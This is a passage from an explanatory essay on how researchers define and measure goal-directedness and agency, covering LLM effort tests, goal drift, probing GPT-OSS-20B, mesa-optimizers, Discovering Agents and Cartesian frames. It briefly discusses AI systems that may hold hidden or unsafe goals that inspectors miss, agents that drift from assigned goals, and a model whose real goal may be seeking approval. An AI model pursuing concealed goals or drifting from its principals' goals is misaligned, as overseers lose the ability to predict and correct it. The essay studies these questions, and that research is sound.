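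The measure has some attractive properties. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the score, unlike in the compression approach to optimization. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that optimal policies scored lower as the goal region grew, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers let an algorithm search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal than the real one explained their behaviour better.

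Shah's problem returns if you choose the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions are the target, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would tell you little. The score can also be misleadingly low if a system is pursuing something nobody thought to include. They advise reading the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. Observers who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the environment should get the same number, so this measure is frame-dependent.

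### Tests on language models

A system that tries hard and fails would score badly on most of these measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the system's abilities allow − random result).

Suppose stacking blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, and a model builds a 17 cm tower when its skill at measuring would have let it reach 18 cm. The model scores two thirds because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random stacking.

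In one of Everitt and colleagues' four tasks, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from three to five blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, they separately asked it to work out the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would have built with errors as large as those in its estimates. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each number of blocks.

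Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. They ran these tests in spring 2025, so the scores don't describe today's models.

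The score depends on how the experimenter divides a task into subtasks, and several models looked fully goal-directed on one task but not on others. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing a different goal very well, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal over time. They gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but every model drifted to some degree.

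In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, move through grids of different sizes to reach a goal square. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

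They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered an approximate map of the grid, which placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers used this map to check whether a mistake made sense given what the model seemed to believe. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map.

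That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a fairly open grid about half of the possible moves bring you closer to any given square. Many mistakes would therefore fit even a goal placed at random. Overall, the real grid matched the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did (87% against 83%). Arghal and colleagues also changed the internal activity directly, but this affected the model's moves only when they changed every layer at once. The probes therefore show that the network contains information about the goal's location, but how the model uses it remains uncertain.

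### Defining optimizers by internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training a neural network is a search of this kind. If the trained network runs a search of its own, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*. The bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition either, because its designer did the searching.

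The distinction matters most when a system meets unfamiliar conditions, as the blue-shooting robot did. A system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might head for other red objects once the doors are blue. If the network contains an explicit objective, you could in principle read that objective and learn beforehand whether the system would do this.

People who prefer a behavioural definition can reply that a system doesn't need to search to be capable or dangerous. The policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo can play at a high level without looking ahead through possible moves. Orseau and colleagues think there is strong reason to describe it as an agent, since "it wants to win" is far simpler than a long list of weights. Hubinger and colleagues probably wouldn't count it as an optimizer, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor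 sufficient for the coherent, unsafe goals that worry them.

The observer also has to decide which activity in a network counts as a plan or an objective. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a strict condition for this kind of labelling. They assign each internal state of a machine some beliefs about a hidden world. When the machine receives an input, the beliefs assigned to its next state must be exactly the old beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and its actions must be the best ones given its beliefs and some goal.

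Anyone who knows how the machine works can check this condition, but many interpretations may satisfy it. For example, an interpretation can assume a world with only one state, where every action earns the same reward. The beliefs then never need to change and every action is optimal, so any machine fits. Shah's problem therefore applies to internal states as well as to behaviour. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, which makes the observer's contribution explicit.

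### From competence to internal structure

Wentworth has proposed looking for *selection theorems*, which would show what internal structure a system must have if evolution, training or a market has selected it for doing well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes only that the controller's policy is deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every situation would meet that condition. The theorem looks like an early selection theorem because people often misread it as showing that anything able to control a system must contain a model of that system.

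Their own theorem is about agents that accept goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n steps. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that you can then work out the probability P of any transition in the environment from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, you could ask it to make a door open either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. By varying the threshold and seeing where the agent's choice changes, you can estimate roughly how often the door opens. For P = ½, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error in this estimate is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the maximum error rises to 0.10.

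The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without revealing anything about these probabilities. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

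This is strong evidence that competent behaviour constrains what a system must contain, regardless of who observes it. But it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what its goals are. Richens and colleagues explain that given any two of the environment, the goal and the policy, you can try to work out the third. Their method starts from the goal, whereas inferring a goal requires knowing the environment, or at least what the system believes about it. Someone checking an AI for hidden goals may know neither its goals nor its beliefs.

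### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to maximum entropy goal-directedness are weak. For example, they say that a mouse in a grid without cheese would count as pursuing cheese, since every strategy is equally good. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the mouse would score zero. A score of zero means that its behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

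Their argument about granularity is better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. You can always make a goal more specific, and the behaviour you have observed may fit both versions. They also argue that measures built for a single agent become impractical when agents reason about each other, because one mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other mouse will do.

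Rajcic and Søgaard use an experiment to argue against attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and gave the raw weights to a second classifier, which did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because different weights can achieve the same goal.

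The experiment shows very little about large models. The "goals" were two ways of sorting points, and none of the networks acted on anything. You could probably tell the two kinds of network apart by running them on a few examples. If so, the weights do contain the difference, and the classifier failed to extract it. Researchers who probe language models usually read the activity an input produces, as Arghal and colleagues did, and their accuracy is well above chance.

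Rajcic and Søgaard also say that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to observe it. Velocity is also relative to a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another. Nobody has a rule for converting a score for "wants cheese" into one for "wants cheese now", so results from different frameworks will be hard to compare until someone finds one.

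In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) want to base agency on mechanism. They divide systems into three classes. Class I systems react to inputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with the system's own activity. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system.

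However, their classes depend on a frame too. Any system whose rules change can also be described as having fixed rules and a larger memory, if you count the changing rules as part of that memory. Kagan and colleagues list an on/off thermostat in Class I and a "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although both names usually refer to a controller that switches fully on or fully off. A chatbot is also hard to classify, because its weights typically stay fixed during a conversation, which suggests Class II, but how it processes each new word depends on everything before it, which suggests Class III.

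## Tests by intervention and the choice of an agent's boundary

Most of the measures so far rely on what a system does in the situations it meets. An experimenter can learn more by changing the effects of the system's actions and watching whether its behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

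### The mouse on the ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds goes right.

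Suppose we change the 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that is after cheese will start going left, but one that merely has a habit of turning right will keep doing so. Before the change, nobody could have told the two apart by watching them.

The mouse has to learn about the change. If you secretly move the cheese for a single trial, even a determined mouse will go the wrong way. The change also has to be big enough to change which choice is better. If you lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, right is still the better choice, by 0.65 to 0.35, and both mice behave as before.

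The same method can show what the mouse wants. If you make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side, it will change its choice, so it seems to care where it lands. But if you then deliver the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, it will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

### How the algorithm finds agents

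The algorithm works on a causal model in which every variable has a *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy, and the mechanism of its position is the slipperiness of the ice. The algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which ones respond. It labels one variable a decision and another its goal if the decision's mechanism responds to the goal's mechanism in a particular way:

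- It still responds when the goal no longer affects anything else, which rules out things the agent wants only as a means.
- It stops responding when the decision no longer affects anything, which rules out changes that have nothing to do with the decision's consequences.

Decisions and goals that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions. Experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, with the agents aware of the change. Agents must always respond optimally, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Each agent must have a goal that its own decisions can affect, and separate agents can't share a goal. If a robot and a human both pursue the human's goal, for example, the procedure merges them into one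 agent.

The remaining assumption, that only decisions respond in the way the algorithm tests for, is close to the definition of an agent. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm finds agents in systems that fit the definition, but it can't show that the definition is right.

The procedure could also require a lot of computation. In the discussion of his online summary, *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), Kenton guessed that the computation grows with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly how the number of pairs to compare grows. But as written, the algorithm may have to try every setting of all the other variables for each pair, and the number of settings doubles with every two-valued variable added. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts, so it hardly matters whether the algorithm is practical.

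### Rocks, thermostats and language models

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticize Orseau and colleagues' method of telling agents from devices. That method is based only on what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock as an agent even though it fits the pipe by chance.

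Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether you include its designers. If you replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a process that trains an AI system by reward is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally isn't an agent, because it generally won't adapt once its developers freeze it.

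In the discussion under zac_kenton's summary, Everitt said that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and a spinal reflex from evolution. He contrasted these with "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning them. This resembles the view that selection history fixes purpose, but the two views differ on Davidson's swamp copy. The copy would change its route if it learned that a bridge was closed, so by Everitt's criterion it is an agent even though it has no selection history.

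A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify because the result depends on what counts as its policy. Suppose a model is tidying a folder with two commands, one that archives files and one that deletes them. Someone swaps the commands' effects, and after seeing the result of its next command, the model switches to the other one. If its policy is how it chooses commands during the rest of this task, the policy has changed and the model passes the test. But the model fails, like the thermostat, if its policy is the complete rule that links every possible transcript to a response, because that rule is the same as before.

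An example in Kenton and colleagues' appendix supports the second reading, although they did not test a language model. In the example, a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Its code can stay fixed, like a language model's weights, but they treat its policy as changing with earlier payoffs, and their algorithm labels its choice a decision. By that standard, a language model that adapts to new consequences within a conversation is an agent in that conversation.

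Inspectors could still misread the result. A model that doesn't register that the commands have changed won't adapt, so it will look less like an agent than it is. The goal the test finds may also be only a means to something the inspectors didn't record. If they record which files the model archives but not whether the user approves, they could conclude that its goal is to archive files when its goal is to get approval.

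Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that you have to decide what counts as a policy before you can apply the definition to a physical system. He doubted that there is an objectively right way to decide this. Everitt replied that when a game is played repeatedly, there is a natural way to separate the policy from the individual moves. For a language model, though, someone still has to decide whether one round of the game is a single command, a task or a whole conversation.

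### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. In their example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the goal if the readings are left out. These descriptions are consistent, since people chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer and wanted that thermometer to get correct readings.

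The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed model has two agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims for a high rating from the critic. A model that includes only the action, the reward and the action's effect on the surroundings has one agent, which acts to get reward.

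Both descriptions are accurate. But it would be a mistake to use the detailed variables and treat only the critic as an agent, because you would then conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The algorithm corrects this mistake by identifying the actor's choice as a decision too. So an observer who chooses the variables can still be wrong about which of them are decisions.

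zac_kenton expected that coarse-graining would change the number of agents but not whether there are any, though without results to confirm it. This can't be true of every coarse-graining. If you record only which way the mouse turns, the model contains no consequences for it to respond to, and the algorithm finds no agent.

### Embedded agents and Cartesian frames

Flint avoided drawing a line between an agent and its surroundings by classifying whole systems. In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) explain why that line is hard to draw. They compare two imagined agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is made of the same parts as everything else in it. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and her decisions are events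 in her environment.

Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* makes the dividing line something you choose. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table showing which world results from each combination. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives this example:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
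| **Leave umbrella** | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

An agent *controls* a fact if one of its options makes the fact true and another makes it false, whatever the environment does. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. An agent *observes* a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. This agent can't observe the rain, because it has no option such as "take the umbrella only if it rains".

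If the agent can look outside first, the table gains two rows, one for taking the umbrella only in rain and one for taking it only in sun. The agent now observes the weather, and it also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact, provided the environment has at least one option. An agent that did both could adopt the rule "make this false whenever it is true", which is impossible to follow.

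The same four worlds fit other frames. If you swap the rows and columns of the table above, the weather becomes the agent and the person becomes its environment. If you treat the person and the weather as a single agent, that agent controls everything and observes nothing. These frames are all equally valid mathematically.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) does show how some frames are related. It describes a company that is one agent at one level of description and many at another, with its sales department as a *subagent*. In another example, a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway discovers a third road through the countryside. You can map her old frame into the new one by matching each road with itself, but you can't map the new frame back because the old one doesn't contain the outcome of taking the third road. These maps compare only what agents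 can do, so they don't provide the missing rule for converting one description of a goal into another.

You can't use a Cartesian frame to find out whether the weather is an agent, because you have to assume from the start that whatever you put in the rows can choose freely. The frame also leaves part of Emmy's problem unsolved, because she will take only one of her options and somebody has to say what would have happened if she had taken the others. Kenton and colleagues find this out by experiment, but that requires an experimenter who can intervene from outside.

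### Markov blankets and methods of influence

Some researchers hope to find an agent's boundary in the system's own statistics. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the inside by learning about the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses such blankets to define the boundary between an organism and its environment in his free-energy principle, a theory of life and mind.

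Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, object that this treats two different ideas as one. The first, which they call a "Pearl blanket" after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for reasoning with a model. The second, a "Friston blanket", is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, a claim that requires strong further assumptions.

The difference matters, for example, in a heating system where a sensor controls a switch and the boiler runs only if the switch is on and there is gas. The blanket around the switch consists of the sensor, the boiler and the gas supply. The gas supply is included because, if you know that the boiler is off and learn that there is gas, you can infer that the switch is off. Few people would call the gas supply part of the switch's boundary, and it drops out of the blanket if the modeller leaves it out of the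 model.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between the two interpretations of Markov blankets. That may be right, since a cell membrane could be both a blanket in a good model and a physical boundary. But the mathematics alone can't show this, so a biologist would need evidence about the membrane.

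Researchers who use Friston's approach also have to choose variables when they measure agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use *empowerment*, the amount of information a system's actions can carry about what it expects to observe next. In their simulated maze, the system has three actions, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per step. Splitting one action into several with different results would raise this limit.

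The biologist Michael Levin proposes a more practical test in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. He ranks systems by which methods of influence work on them. You have to alter a clock's parts to change what it does, but you can change a thermostat's set temperature, reward a dog, or give a person reasons. Experiments can show whether a method works, so observers can be wrong about it. However, a system's rank also depends on which methods people have thought to try, so it is partly capacity-dependent. The ranking also doesn't identify goals. A chatbot that changes its answer when a user gives it a good reason would rank near the person, even if nobody knew what it was trying to achieve.

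### Is the choice of frame arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that someone has to make a choice before checking each of these conditions.

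They illustrate the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. They rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables for the source of action, and raise the same problem as Shah for goals, that any behaviour fits some goal. Adaptation raises the same difficulty as the language model's policy. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

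This is a good argument that you need a frame to measure agency, but it doesn't follow that the answer varies from one frame to another. Measuring the speed of light in a vacuum also requires a frame, yet every observer moving at a constant velocity gets the same result. The answer also doesn't have to vary just because each condition does. A thermostat that had a goal but didn't adapt in one frame, and adapted but had no goal in another, would fail the definition in both.

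The evidence about the source of action is also weaker than Abel and colleagues suggest. They cite Kenton and colleagues for the claim that a system can appear to contain an agent under one plausible choice of variables and no agent under another. But every accurate model in the thermometer and actor-critic examples contains at least one agent. The thermostat example is better evidence, though including the thermostat's designers in the model arguably changes which system you are asking about.

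Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame "arbitrary". But several frames can be possible without being equally good. Suppose you leave the cheese out of the mouse model and record only the mouse's choice and where it lands. If you then apply Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, you will infer that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. This works until the cheese moves and the mouse starts going left for a reason your model leaves out. Someone who included the cheese would have predicted the change, and you could both see that their frame was better. The choice is not arbitrary if predictive power is a way to choose between frames, which Abel and colleagues themselves suggest as a possibility but leave open.

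Prediction can't always settle where to draw an agent's boundary. "Will this thermostat adapt if I replace the heater?" and "Would its designers have built it differently?" are both reasonable questions but call for different boundaries. Your purposes determine which question you ask, but not its answer. It is harder to choose between two frames that predict equally well overall but disagree about particular actions, as Jones's and Brown's did about Ella.

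Abel and colleagues appear to have received no published reply, although others, including Kagan and colleagues, defend opposing views. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) favours "agent determinism", which tries to explain how agents initiate their own actions, over accounts based on the intentional stance. But to test whether an action began with the agent, you would still have to decide where the agent's boundary lies.
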